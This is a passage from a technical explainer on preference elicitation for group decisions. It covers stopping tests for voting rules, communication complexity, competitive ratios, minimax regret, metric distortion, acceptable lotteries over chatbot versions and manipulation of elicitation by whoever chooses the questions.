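Walsh agrees with Xia and Conitzer that the Borda test is fast for single comparisons, but they disagree about Copeland. Citing work from 2002, Walsh lists the Copeland test as easy for both whole ballots and single comparisons, with any number of options. Konczak and Lang describe that work as dealing with cases where some people have voted and others have not, which is the whole-ballot problem. They left the single-comparison problem for Copeland open and suspected it might be hard. Xia and Conitzer later proved that it is coNP-complete, even when each ballot has at most eight undecided pairs. Walsh's claim about Copeland should therefore be limited to whole ballots, or to a fixed number of options with equal votes.

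With whole ballots, the worst case for the leader is easy to find. Everyone with a blank ballot puts a rival first and the leader last, which gives the rival as many wins as possible and the leader as few as possible. With single comparisons, the answers already given may rule this case out. In Xia and Conitzer's proof, the rival c must beat d to overtake the leader w. Some unfinished ballots already have w above c, and d above three other options, so anyone who puts c above d must also put w above those three. If the same option falls below w on two such ballots, w gains another win and c fails to overtake w. To find out whether c can overtake w, the collector must determine whether there are enough ballots whose sets of three don't overlap, which is another NP-complete problem.

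A collector who uses one of the hard rules can run a simpler, more cautious test. Lang, Pini and colleagues (2012) do this for knockout voting by recording only which pairwise majorities are certain and treating each of the others as free to go either way. Any option that wins in all the resulting cases is a necessary winner, but the test can miss others. When the two unfinished ballots in the knockout example each have weight 5, the test treats A against B, B against C, and C against D as independent. C then appears able to win, so the collector asks another question even though D is certain to win. Such errors waste some of the overseers' time but never produce a wrong winner.

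If the collector has already established a Condorcet winner, she can stop under either the knockout or the Copeland rule without running the hard test. A Condorcet winner beats every other option, so it wins a knockout whatever the bracket, and it wins under Copeland because it beats more options than any rival does. She can't stop for the same reason under instant runoff, where a Condorcet winner can lose, as the instant-runoff example shows.

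### What transitivity adds

A person's preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means that she prefers A to C. All the completions discussed so far assume this, because they give each person a ranking. Transitivity reduces the number of questions, since two answers can imply a third. It also causes much of the computational difficulty, because it links missing answers that would otherwise be independent. Walsh notes that predicting the winner of a knockout might be easy without transitivity.

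The counts in the nine-overseer example do not depend on transitivity, because five people compared A directly with both rivals. Suppose instead that those five said they prefer A to B and B to C. The collector infers that they prefer A to C, counts a majority for A over each rival and stops, again after ten answers. But if one of the five has a circular preference and prefers C to A, and the other four overseers also prefer C to A, then C beats A by 5 to 4 and A is not the Condorcet winner. The collector misses this by not asking the five to compare A with C.

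She can guard against this by counting only direct answers when deciding whether to stop. In this case, she would also have to ask about A and C. The precaution matters most when the majority is narrow, because one wrong inference can then reverse the result.

### What single-peaked preferences add

Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that everyone has a favourite point and likes options less as they get further from it in either direction. Answer length is a plausible example, since someone whose ideal answer is short should prefer a medium answer to a long one. With three options, single-peakedness rules out the two rankings that put the middle option last. With ten, it leaves 512 of the 3.6 million possible rankings.

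Under this assumption, one answer can replace two. Suppose that A is short, B is medium and C is long. An overseer who prefers A to B must like A best and therefore prefer B to C, so the collector knows her whole ranking. Five such answers establish that A is the Condorcet winner, instead of the ten needed before.

It can also settle the Borda winner sooner. Suppose A is now the medium response, with B shorter and C longer, and five people have put A first, as in the original example. The other four can't put A last, so A gets at least one point from each. A's lowest possible score is now 14 and neither rival can exceed 13, so the same ten answers that left the Borda result open before now settle it.

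Walsh shows that single-peakedness also makes the knockout test fast. When the number of people or their total weight is odd, there is always a Condorcet winner, the favourite of the middle person when people are lined up by their favourites. A knockout always selects that option, so the collector can use the simple Condorcet test. The test for instant runoff remains hard for single-peaked ballots, and in the example with weights of 2, 4 and 6, every ballot that led to C's victory was single-peaked.

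These conclusions require the collector to know the line beforehand, and Walsh leaves open what happens otherwise. A more practical problem is that the overseers' preferences may not be single-peaked. People who want either a quick answer or a thorough one may dislike a medium response that is neither. Suppose the last four overseers in the Borda case rank the short response B first, the long response C second and the medium response A last. The collector who assumed single-peakedness stopped after ten answers and chose A, but B wins by 13 points to 10.

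The same can happen when A is the short response. Five people prefer it to the medium one, and the collector infers that they also prefer it to the long one, C. If all five actually prefer C, then C has a majority over A. Every answer was correct, so fatigue and slips did not cause this error.

Stopping early also makes it hard to discover that the single-peaked assumption is wrong. The collector has to ask an overseer to compare the middle response with both of the others to see that the overseer ranks it last, and the assumption often makes one of those questions seem unnecessary. Before relying on the assumption, the collector could ask a few randomly chosen overseers the questions she would otherwise skip. One overseer who ranks the middle response last shows that the assumption doesn't hold for the whole group, but finding none among a few overseers doesn't show that it holds for everyone.

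## How many questions does certainty about a group's choice take?

In the worst case, certainty about a Borda or Copeland winner requires nearly all the information people could give about their rankings. Real groups usually require much less. On thousands of real sets of rankings, a simple method typically needed about twice as many questions as someone who already knew the rankings would need to prove the result. Those questions were requests for a person's next favourite option, however, and answering one can take dozens of pairwise comparisons.

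### What the worst case requires

A voting rule's communication complexity is the number of bits that people must send in the worst case if the collector asks the best possible series of questions. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, studied eleven rules and found matching upper and lower bounds for nine of them. Instant runoff was one of the two exceptions until de Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, closed the gap. With n people and m options:

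| Voting rule | Bits needed, ignoring constants | 100 people, 50 options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | n log m | 560 |
| Instant runoff | n (log m)² | 3,200 |
| Knockout | nm | 5,000 |
| Borda, Copeland | nm log m | 28,000 |

A pairwise answer carries at most one bit, so a minimum number of bits is also a minimum number of comparisons. Sending 100 complete rankings of 50 options takes about 21,400 bits, and this total has the same order of growth as the figure in the last row. For Borda and Copeland, clever questions can therefore guarantee at most a constant-factor saving over collecting complete rankings.

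The lower bounds use a fooling set, a collection of profiles (a profile is everyone's rankings taken together) that all have the same winner. Any two of these profiles can be mixed, taking each person's ballot from one or the other, to give a different winner. If two profiles in the set produced identical answers, every mixture of them would too, and the collector would announce the wrong winner for one of the mixtures. Each profile therefore needs its own sequence of answers, and b yes-or-no answers allow only 2ᵇ sequences.

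De Panafieu and colleagues illustrate this with six people and three options under instant runoff, where ties count against the later letter. Two people rank A, C, B, two rank B, C, A, one ranks C, A, B and one ranks C, B, A. Each option has two first places, so C is eliminated, then B, and A wins. If the fourth and fifth people swap ballots, A still wins. But if the fourth person switches to C, A, B and the fifth keeps that ranking too, B is eliminated first and C wins. There are 180 ways to distribute these six ballots among six people, and seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁷ = 128 cases, so no procedure can always finish with fewer than eight.

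Instant runoff needs few questions, even though its stopping test is hard to compute. The collector asks everyone for a favourite. She then repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest supporters and asks only those supporters for their favourite among the remaining options, stopping when one option has a majority. With n people and k options remaining, the eliminated option has at most n/k supporters, so 100 people and 50 options require at most 300 follow-up questions and 400 questions in all. Complete rankings would take 4,900 questions, or 49 per person, since the last place follows from the other 49. She never has to run the stopping test, because the eliminations determine whom she asks next and the counts of favourites show when an option has a majority.

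Service and Adams (2012) point out in *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules* that the lower bounds for Borda and Copeland rely on near-ties, where the winner leads by only a constant number of points however many people vote. We can infer little from such worst cases about how many questions an ordinary group needs.

### Measuring against hindsight

Shah and Yu account for how hard each profile is by dividing the number of questions a method asks by the fewest that would have proved the winner in hindsight. The competitive ratio is the largest value of this fraction over all profiles. A near-tie can take thousands of questions without raising the ratio if any proof would also have taken thousands. The ratio is high when a short proof exists but the method can't find it.

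Each question counted in the fraction asks one person for her next favourite. For plurality, the obvious method is to ask all n people for their favourite. Proving which option wins takes at least n/2 questions, because if the collector has asked fewer than half the people, all the others could share a different favourite, which would then win. The fraction is therefore at most 2.

No method can guarantee, for groups of every size, a ratio below 2 between the number of people asked and the number who would have been enough in hindsight. Suppose there are 101 people and, in whatever order the collector asks them, the first 50 name A and the next 50 name B. She can't stop before asking the last person, who names A. The 51 people who named A would have been enough, so the ratio is 101/51, or about 1.98. It approaches 2 as the group grows.

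### Borda, one level at a time

Under Borda, first choices alone may not determine the winner, and asking for complete rankings wastes questions when everyone agrees. A compromise is to ask everyone for a first choice, then everyone for a second, and so on until the winner is certain. Shah and Yu's LevelPruning improves on this by no longer asking people whose remaining choices can't affect the result.

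Suppose five people each rank six options, with scores running from 5 points for first place down to 0 for last. Persons 1 and 2 put A first and B second. Persons 3 and 4 put B first and A second. Person 5 ranks the options C, D, E, F, A, B.

After each level, the collector computes a lower and an upper score for every option. The lower score is what the option would get if everyone who hasn't named it ranked it last, and the upper score is what it would get if they all named it next.

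| Questions so far | A | B | C | D | E, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10–22 | 10–22 | 5–21 | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| 10 | 18–21 | 18–21 | 5–17 | 4–16 | 0–15 |
| 11 | 18–20 | 18–20 | out | out | out |
| 12 | 18–19 | 18–19 | out | out | out |
| 13 | 19 | 18 | out | out | out |

After ten questions, A and B each have at least 18 points and no other option can exceed 17, so only A and B can still win. Persons 1 to 4 have already placed both, so the collector asks them nothing more. Person 5, who has placed neither, names E, then F, then A. This leaves B last, and A wins by 19 points to 18.

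That makes 13 questions, compared with 25 if the collector had kept asking everyone. In hindsight, 12 would have been enough, since person 2's second choice wasn't needed. The difference grows with the size of the problem. With 101 people and 50 options in the same pattern, asking everyone at every level takes 4,949 questions, while LevelPruning takes 249.

As discussed in the previous section, comparing one option's lowest possible Borda score with another's highest can fail to show that the winner is already certain, because the two scores may be impossible together. This problem does not arise when each question asks for a person's next favourite. Someone who has named neither A nor B could still name B next and put A last, which gives B its highest possible score and A its lowest on the same ballot.

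### How high the ratio can go

| Voting rule | Best known ratio | No method can do better than |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 2 |
| Top-k approval, k at least 2 | k | k |
| Borda | order √m | 3 |
| Any Condorcet-consistent rule | order m | order m |

(Under top-k approval, each person gives one point to each of her k favourites.)

The lower bound of 3 for Borda needs only three options. Suppose 20 of 30 people rank A, B, C and the other 10 rank B, C, A, so A and B tie on 40 points. If one person swaps her second and third choices, A becomes the sole winner. Any method may have to ask everyone for a first and second choice before it reaches her, which takes 60 questions. Someone who already knew the rankings could prove the result with 22. With larger groups in the same proportions, the ratio between these two numbers approaches 3.

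LevelPruning has a ratio of at most order m^(2/3), and Shah and Yu construct profiles on which it reaches order √m. The ratio of their other algorithm, MultiScaleScore, never exceeds order √m. MultiScaleScore relies on the fact that any proof takes at least n(r − 1) questions, where r is the winner's average rank. Before any questions, a rival could score up to n(m − 1) points. Each question lowers that maximum by at most one, and a proof must lower it to the winner's score, which is n(m − r).

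The collector therefore looks for a winner with an average rank of 1, then of 2 or better, then of 4 or better, doubling the target until it is close to √m. For a target of g, she asks everyone for their top 2g options, which leaves fewer than 2g options that could still meet the target. For each of these in turn, she questions people who haven't named it until she knows its score or it can no longer meet the target. If any option meets the target, the highest-scoring one wins. If no option meets any of the targets, she asks for complete rankings, but any proof of the winner would then have taken on the order of n√m questions anyway.

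Shah and Yu report that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI language model, derived this entire result, starting from their earlier m^(2/3) bound. Under Borda, asking for complete rankings never gives a ratio above m. The proven bound of 20√m is lower than that only when there are more than 400 options. Shah and Yu leave open whether some method keeps the Borda ratio below a fixed number for every m.

### Why Condorcet rules are worse

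For Condorcet-consistent rules, no method can do much better in the worst case than asking for everything. The construction behind this result hides the decisive answers at the bottom of a few ballots. Here it is with 100 people and 50 options, where X and Y each stand for a block of 24 options:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49 | W, C, X, Y |
| 2 | Y, C, W, X |
| 2 | X, C, W, Y |
| 45 | X, Y, C, W |
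| 2 | X, Y, W, C |

W is the Condorcet winner, with 51 votes against every other option. It beats C only because of the two people in the last row. If they preferred C to W, C would have 51 votes against every other option and would win instead.

Those two people give the same first 48 answers as the 45 people above them, so the collector can't tell them apart until the 49th question. If she reaches them last, she must ask at least 46 people 49 questions each, or 2,254 in total. Someone with hindsight would ask W's 49 supporters for their favourite and question only six other people in depth, for a total of 251 questions. The ratio is about 9 here and about 47 with 10,000 people in the same pattern. Choosing people at random would help only a little, since the collector would still question about 32 of the 47 on average before finding both.

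### What happened on real rankings

Shah and Yu ran LevelPruning on complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. For each of seven voting rules, they computed the shortest proof with an integer program, a standard optimisation method, and limited each computation to 60 seconds. The time limit excluded fewer than 1% of the profiles and left at least 7,000 for every rule.

The median ratio was usually close to 2 and did not clearly rise as the number of options grew. The method did slightly better on Borda and slightly worse on veto. Copeland and minimax, which are Condorcet-consistent, also had medians near 2, although their worst-case guarantee is much weaker than those for plurality and Borda. Pruning helped noticeably for Borda, modestly for Copeland and minimax, and not at all for plurality, veto and a rule that counts the top half of each ballot.

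This is probably because the bad profiles need several coincidences at once. In the 100-person example, every majority for W is 51 to 49, and the two people who decide the result give the same first 48 answers as 45 others. If W beat C by 60 to 40, the collector could leave many of the deep ballots unfinished. A profile that is merely close is less of a problem, because its shortest proof is long too.

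Shah and Yu also found that the shortest proofs under Copeland and minimax often skip people who rank the winner low and rely on its supporters instead. LevelPruning can't identify the supporters, so it questions most people to the same depth, which probably accounts for much of the remaining factor of two.

A ratio of 2 doesn't guarantee a large saving. If the shortest proof needs 40% of all the answers, a collector with a ratio of 2 asks for 80% of them. The median also leaves out the hard half of the profiles, and the experiments did not include MultiScaleScore.

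### The price of a favourite in comparisons

Finding someone's favourite among 50 options takes 49 pairwise comparisons, but finding each later favourite takes far fewer if the collector runs the search as a knockout and keeps the results. The second favourite must have lost directly to the first, and in a balanced bracket at most six options did, so the collector can find it with at most five more comparisons. Each later favourite also takes at most five, because the collector replays only the matches on the previous favourite's path.

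In the Borda pattern with 101 people and 50 options, LevelPruning's 249 next-favourite questions require about 5,700 comparisons, 4,949 of them to find each person's first favourite. Sorting everyone's options takes at least 21,700 comparisons. LevelPruning therefore needs a twentieth as many next-favourite questions as collecting complete rankings, but more than a quarter as many comparisons.

Pairwise queries are sometimes better. When only A and B can still win and only one person has placed neither, asking that person "A or B?" settles the result. This one question replaces three in the five-person example and 47 in the larger version.

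Shah and Yu leave competitive ratios for pairwise queries to future work, but a rough calculation suggests that the gap for Condorcet winners would be smaller. To prove that W is the Condorcet winner among 50 options, more than half the people must have put it above each of its 49 rivals. Placing W above 49 options on one ballot takes at least 49 comparisons, even with transitivity, so the proof takes more than 24 comparisons per person on average. Sorting all 50 options takes at most 237 per person by a standard method. The ratio therefore can't exceed about 10 however large the group is, while for next-favourite questions it can approach 49. The ratio is lower for pairwise queries mainly because the shortest proof takes many more questions.

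### When the options lie on a line

If people's preferences are single-peaked along a line that the collector knows, finding one person's favourite among 50 options takes 6 comparisons instead of 49. Conitzer (2009), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, finds it by binary search. Suppose the options are responses ordered from shortest to longest. The collector first asks an overseer to compare the 25th with the 26th. If she prefers the 25th, her favourite must be that one or a shorter one, so the collector next asks about two neighbours near the middle of the shorter half.

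Her next favourite must be one of the two neighbours of her first, so a single comparison finds it. The same holds for each later favourite until one end of the line is reached, after which the order of the rest is known. These are Conitzer's limits for learning one person's complete ranking:

| What the collector knows | Comparisons, at most | With 50 options |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the line | order m log m | at least 215 in the worst case |
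| One other person's complete ranking | 4m − 6 | 194 |
| The order of the options | m − 2 + ⌈log₂ m⌉ | 54 |
| Exact positions, if people rank options by distance | 2⌈log₂ m⌉ | 12 |

The second row applies when preferences are single-peaked along a line that the collector doesn't know. In Conitzer's simulations, the method for this case needed about 3m comparisons on average.

The saving is even larger if the collector wants only the Condorcet winner. With an odd number of people, this is the median of their favourites, so 101 people need at most 606 comparisons, compared with 4,949 to find the same favourites without the line. After each question, she can also drop the people whose favourites lie in the half of the remaining options that doesn't contain the median, which reduces the total to about 200 if favourites are spread evenly. Conitzer proves that ranking all 50 options by majority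 preference can take at least 1,275 comparisons for a group of this size, even when the order of the options is known.

All these figures assume that preferences are single-peaked, which may not be true of real people, and Conitzer knew of no empirical studies of how often voters' preferences are. One option out of place can lead the search to a badly wrong answer. Suppose there are eight options on a line and a person ranks them, from best to worst, 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8, perhaps because she has a personal reason to like option 5. When the first question, "4 or 5?", is put to her, she picks 5, so the search considers only options 5 to 8. After two more questions it reports option 5 as her favourite, although she ranks it fourth and option 1 first.

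Conitzer proposes checking the inferred ranking by asking the person to compare each option with the one below it. If any answer is unexpected, the collector sorts that person's options without the assumption. With 50 options, the check adds up to 49 comparisons to the original 54, for a total of 103. That is less than half of the 215 needed without the assumption, so the method still saves comparisons when most people pass. But a collector who needs only favourites saves almost nothing if she checks everyone, because confirming a favourite without relying on the line takes about as many comparisons as finding it from scratch.

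## How much is saved by stopping at a choice that is good enough?

Finding a group's winner with certainty can require most of the answers its members could give, and much of that effort goes into separating nearly equal options. Someone collecting answers can stop sooner if they will accept a small loss. With one set of Irish election ballots, reducing the largest possible loss to 18% of its starting value took fewer than a third as many comparisons as finding the winner for certain. The saving depends on how the collector measures loss, and accepting any loss also gives whoever chooses the questions some influence over the result.

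### The option with the smallest worst loss

Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, use a quantity called maximum regret:

maximum regret of option a = the largest value, over all completions and all options w, of (score of w − score of a)

For each option, the collector finds the completion in which it falls furthest behind the winner. That gap is the option's maximum regret. She picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, called the minimax-regret choice, and stops when that regret is within a tolerance she set beforehand. ALEC had a similar loss tolerance for one person's choice but allowed a 10% risk of exceeding it, whereas here the limit holds in every completion. If she sets the tolerance to zero, she stops only when the option is certain to win or tie however people answer.

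For Borda, the collector adds up each rival's largest possible leads, as in Xia and Conitzer's test for a certain winner. It then uses the size of the total, where the test uses only the sign.

In the earlier example of nine overseers and three responses, five people have put A above both B and C. Before any answers, every response has a maximum regret of 18 points, because everyone might rank it last and the same rival first. After the five people's ten answers, B and C still have a maximum regret of 18, but A's is 3. A collector with a tolerance of 3 can stop and choose A.

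If the collector's tolerance is lower, she asks about the completion in which the leading option, A, loses by the most. Lu and Boutilier's current solution strategy takes the leading option and the rival that could beat it by the most, and looks for the answer that would reduce the rival's lead furthest. Here B and C could beat A by the same amount, so suppose she takes B. Each of the four silent people could still add 2 points to B's lead over A. If one of them prefers A to B, that person's ballot will instead reduce the lead by at least 1 point, a change of at least 3. Asking one of the first five people "B or C?" could change the lead by only 1 point, so the collector asks a silent person "A or B?".

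| Answers so far | B's largest lead over A | C's largest lead over A | A's maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Five people put A first (10 answers) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A sixth person prefers A to B (11) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A seventh person prefers A to C (12) | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A is now certain to win after 12 answers, one fewer than when the collector finished each person's questions before moving to the next. The strategy is optimistic because it ranks each question by the most helpful answer it could receive. If the sixth person had preferred B, A's maximum regret would have stayed at 3.

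The minimax-regret choice is sometimes an option that can't win. Lu and Boutilier show this for 2-approval, under which each person gives a point to each of her two favourites. In a nine-person version of their example, two people favour A and B, and two favour B and C. The other five each like either A or C best and leave B out of their top two, but the collector doesn't yet know which they prefer. B will finish with 4 points and can't win, because at least three of those five will like the same option best, giving it at least 5 points. B is still the minimax-regret choice, because choosing it loses at most 3 points, while choosing A could lose 5, if all five like C best and leave A out of their top two. A collector who stops here with a tolerance of 3 will announce an option she knows is not the winner, which may be hard to defend to the voters.

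### What the tolerance saves

Lu and Boutilier tested the strategy by answering its questions from recorded rankings. One dataset has 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and the other has 3,662 complete ballots for twelve candidates in the Dublin North constituency in 2002. They used the Borda rule and measured the average number of comparisons per person:

| Data | Target | Random questions | Current solution strategy |
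|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Zero regret | 20.6 | 11.8 |
| Dublin North | Zero regret | 31.2 | 18.6 |
| Dublin North | 18% of the initial regret | 24.0 | 5.8 |

Complete rankings would have taken about 25 comparisons per person for sushi and 33 for Dublin North. Choosing questions well saves a little over 40% of the Dublin North comparisons even when the collector insists on certainty, and accepting some regret saves more than two-thirds of the rest. With random questions, accepting the same regret saves less than a quarter, so most of the benefit of stopping early depends on choosing questions well.

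With twelve candidates, the initial regret is 11 points per person, so 18% of it is about 2 points. The collector then knows only that no other candidate ranks more than about two places above the chosen one on the average ballot. That may be good enough for ordering lunch but not for electing a member of parliament.

### Asking everyone once

The current solution strategy needs every earlier answer before it can select the next question, so people have to wait for one another and may have to come back many times. In an earlier paper, Lu and Boutilier, in *Vote Elicitation with Probabilistic Preference Models*, ask everyone once, for their top k options in order. The collector chooses k by trying different values on sample groups:

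1. She obtains complete rankings for t sample groups, from past decisions or from a statistical model of people's preferences.
2. For each k, she keeps only the top k options on every ballot and calculates the minimax regret of each group.
3. She picks the smallest k that brings the regret within her tolerance in more than a fraction 1 − δ − ξ of the groups.

Here δ is the failure rate she will accept and ξ is an allowance for sampling error. With m options, she needs

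t ≥ ln(2(m − 2)/η) / (2ξ²)

sample groups, where η is the chance that the samples mislead her. With probability at least 1 − η, her k is no larger than the smallest one that truly achieves a failure rate of δ, and a new group will meet the tolerance with probability greater than 1 − δ − 2ξ.

A strong guarantee requires many sample groups. In a simulation with 10 options, 100 people per group, a tolerance of half a Borda point per person and a target of 90%, Lu and Boutilier used 100 sample groups and got k = 4. With that many samples, the theorem guarantees only a 56% chance of meeting the tolerance. Raising this to 88% would take 28,842 groups, more than most developers will have on record. The samples would therefore have to come from a model, and the guarantee would cover only groups drawn from that model.

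A bad model harms the collector less than this suggests. Once she has the top-k lists, she can calculate the group's actual minimax regret without the model, and if it exceeds her tolerance, she can ask for more. The model only affects how often she needs a second round.

In groups of 100 people drawn from the sushi data, knowing each person's top four choices was usually enough for a low regret, and knowing the top five was usually enough to determine the winner. But finding someone's top four out of ten takes up to 18 pairwise comparisons, while the current solution strategy found the winner with certainty using an average of 11.8. Asking each person only once interrupts them less but requires more answers.

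The experiments also show how cautious a worst-case standard is. In simulated groups with fairly similar preferences, the minimax-regret choice was nearly always the true winner after each person had named only her favourite. But the minimax regret didn't reach zero until everyone had named six of the ten options. A collector who trusted a model of people's preferences could use expected regret and stop much sooner but, as with every Bayesian rule, would get no warning if the model was wrong.

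### When loss means distance

Borda points count places on a ballot, whereas people may care a great deal about one place and hardly at all about the next. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha, in *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, measure loss in terms of underlying costs that the collector never sees. They treat people and options as points in a space, and assume that each person prefers whatever is closer to her. An option's social cost is the sum of everyone's distances from it, and

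distortion = the largest possible value of (social cost of the chosen option / social cost of the best option)

Even complete rankings leave some distortion. Suppose 50 people prefer A, 50 prefer B, and the collector picks A. A's supporters might be halfway between the two options, 1 unit from each, while B's supporters are exactly at B, 2 units from A. The total distance is then 50 + 100 = 150 to A and 50 to B, a ratio of 3. If she had picked B, the ratio could also be 3, with B's supporters halfway between the options and A's supporters exactly at A. No deterministic voting rule can guarantee a ratio below 3, and some guarantee that it never exceeds 3.

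With few comparisons, the guarantee is much worse. Ebadian and colleagues prove that if each person answers t questions about m options, the distortion is at least m/t − 1, however the collector chooses the questions. Suppose 100 people each answer five questions about 50 options. The 500 questions mention options 1,000 times, so at least one option appears in no more than 20 questions. At least 80 people have never compared that option with anything, so their answers don't show whether they are exactly at it or far from it. If the collector rejects it, 80 people may be 0 units from it and 2 units from the chosen option, while the other 20 are 1 unit from every option. The total distance is then 180 for the chosen option and 20 for the rejected one, a ratio of 9. If the collector chooses it, the 80 may instead be exactly where all the other options are, and the ratio is again 9.

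Their best method comes within a constant factor of this limit and questions each person only once. The collector takes t + 1 options and a fresh group of people. Each person in the first half of the group gives a point to her favourite option. Each person in the second half then removes a point from her least favourite of the options that still have points. The last option left is compared with t new ones, using a new group of people. The proven distortion is at most 8⌈(m − 1)/t⌉ + 1, which is 81 in the example, so the best possible guarantee is between 9 and 81. These bounds show how the guarantee changes with the number of questions, but they would not reassure anyone about a particular decision.

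The results on adaptivity are more useful. The table shows how distortion grows, ignoring constants:

| What the next question may depend on | Distortion | 50 options, 5 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's earlier answers | m/t | 10 |
| Only the person's own answers | m²/t², up to logarithmic factors | 100 |
| Nothing (all questions fixed in advance) | m²/t | 500 |

If the questions put to a person may depend on other people's answers but not on that person's own, the distortion is at most of order m/t + log m, which is close to the best case. Other people's answers are therefore much more useful for choosing questions than the person's own, because they let the collector drop weak options before the next person arrives.

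Ebadian and colleagues give RLHF as a motivating example, but a language model can produce more responses than anyone could compare. They acknowledge that no method can bound the distortion if nobody sees some of the options. Whoever collects the preferences would then need further assumptions, such as that a small set of features determines what people like.

### A mixture that everyone accepts

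Regret and distortion both add up losses, so a large loss for a few people may have little effect on the total. "Good enough" can also mean that the result meets each person's own minimum standard. This is easier to achieve if the developer can mix options. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, describe a chatbot with two versions. The strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version has rates of 1% and 2%. A safety team will accept at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a hospital will accept at most 9% refusals. Neither version meets both limits, but sending two-thirds of conversations to the strict version and the rest to the lenient one meets both, with rates of about 0.47% and 8.7%.

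A mixture of this kind is a lottery over the options. The developer doesn't know the limits, so they can only propose a lottery and ask whether it is acceptable. When people judge proposals against the current system, each question is a pairwise query in which one option is always the current system.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives a method that either finds a lottery everyone accepts or proves that none exists. In the chatbot case, the developer could start by proposing only the strict version. The safety team accepts but the hospital refuses, so she uses binary search to find the hospital's limit, which is at most 70% strict. She then proposes 70%, and the safety team accepts. If she wants the limit to within a percentage point, this takes about 11 questions, and she can stop without learning the safety team's limit. If a regulator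 also capped harmful replies at 0.3%, it would refuse the 70% mixture. A second search would show that the regulator requires at least 87.5% strict, which proves that no mixture satisfies everyone.

With more options, each person's limit becomes a boundary through the space of lotteries, and finding it takes on the order of m log(1/ε) questions, where ε is the precision. Choo and colleagues also have a randomised version for large groups. For 10,000 people and three options, it would learn roughly 250 people's boundaries instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. That doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of questions, because the developer asks everyone about each new proposal. Based on the two bounds, the total falls only when log(1/ε) is larger than log n, where n is the number of people, so it doesn't fall for 10,000 people and a precision of 1%.

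A prediction can save more questions. If an AI system or a past review suggests the two-thirds mixture, the developer asks the safety team and the hospital about it, both accept, and she needs 2 questions instead of 11. If either refuses, she can start the binary searches near the predicted mixture. Choo and colleagues also consider a predicted order of stakeholders that puts those most likely to object first, which can reduce the number of boundaries she has to learn. A wrong prediction wastes some questions but can't produce a wrong result, because the stakeholders still have to accept the final lottery. This also means that even with a perfect prediction, she has to ask nearly everyone at least once.

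All of this assumes that the answers contain no mistakes. Teh and Goldberg handle independent errors by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. If 20% of answers are wrong, their formula requires asking each of the 11 questions 30 times to be 95% confident that all the majority answers are correct. No person would answer the same question 30 times independently, so in practice this works only for automated evaluations.

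### When somebody has to be disappointed

If no lottery satisfies everyone, a natural fallback is the one that the fewest people reject. Teh and Goldberg prove that finding it can be computationally hard even when the developer knows everyone's limits, though it is feasible for a handful of options. More importantly, they bound the share of unnecessary rejections in the whole population when the developer picks people at random, learns their limits and chooses the best lottery for them. The bound depends on the sample size but not on the population size.

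The proven bound is very loose. With three options, the paper's formula requires a sample of about 285,000 people to guarantee at most 10 percentage points of unnecessary rejections with 95% confidence. In the paper's simulations with 500 people, a random sample of 120 led to an average of less than 2 percentage points of unnecessary rejections. Those populations were synthetic, so the result for real stakeholders is unknown, but it is probably far closer to the simulations than to the formula.

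A fixed list of people gives no such protection. Suppose a developer has three versions and always consults the same 100 of 500 stakeholders, who accept any lottery over versions 1 and 2. The other 400 might all insist on version 1 alone, or all on version 2 alone. However many questions the developer asks the 100, the other 400 may reject the lottery it chooses, even though another would have satisfied all 500.

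Teh and Goldberg also describe limits that hold after any set of answers and could serve as a stopping rule. For each lottery, the developer counts the people who are certain to reject it and those who still might. She picks the lottery with the fewest possible rejections, and the counts limit how many more people could reject it than would reject the best lottery. Each person she hasn't asked adds one to that limit. To be certain of at most 25 unnecessary rejections among 500 people, she must ask at least 475 of them. With a random sample she can ask fewer, but she must accept some risk of exceeding 25.

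### Steering the result with truthful answers

Dey (2017), in *Manipulative Elicitation*, objects that minimax regret creates a new way to rig a vote. Without anyone lying, whoever chooses the questions can collect only the answers that make a favoured option look safe.

Suppose nine people choose by plurality, and eight like X best and one likes W best. A collector who favours W asks each person only to compare W with the options that person likes less. Every answer is true and favours W. Given these answers, W is certain to have one first place and X might have the other eight, so W's maximum regret is 7. Dey puts it at 8, which overlooks W's own first place. Any other option might have no first places while W has all nine, so the maximum regret of every other option is 9. W is therefore the minimax-regret choice, although eight of the nine people prefer X.

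Dey proves that a computer with everyone's complete preferences can quickly find such a set of questions for most common voting rules, including Borda and Copeland. The attack fails only if the favoured option has the lowest score that any option could get. As a defence, Dey proposes requiring a minimum number of people to compare each pair, which makes finding a successful set of questions NP-complete for the same rules. This is weak protection for a small group, because a computer can easily try every possibility with nine people and three options.

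A strict tolerance protects the group better. Maximum regret is an upper bound on the loss no matter which questions were asked, so a collector who may stop only when it falls to 1 can't stop at W. Dey's attack works when the collector can also decide when to stop, or when a fixed budget runs out while the regret is still high.

A collector can still influence which option within the tolerance is chosen. In the Borda example with nine overseers, suppose the first five rank the options A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A. B wins with 13 points to A's 10. If the tolerance is 3, a collector who favours A can ask the first five to compare A with both rivals and stop after ten answers. One who favours B can ask the other four to compare B with both rivals, then ask three of the first five "B or C?". B's maximum regret is then 3, so she stops after 11 answers. With a tolerance of 2, neither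 could have stopped at A, because A is 3 points behind B.

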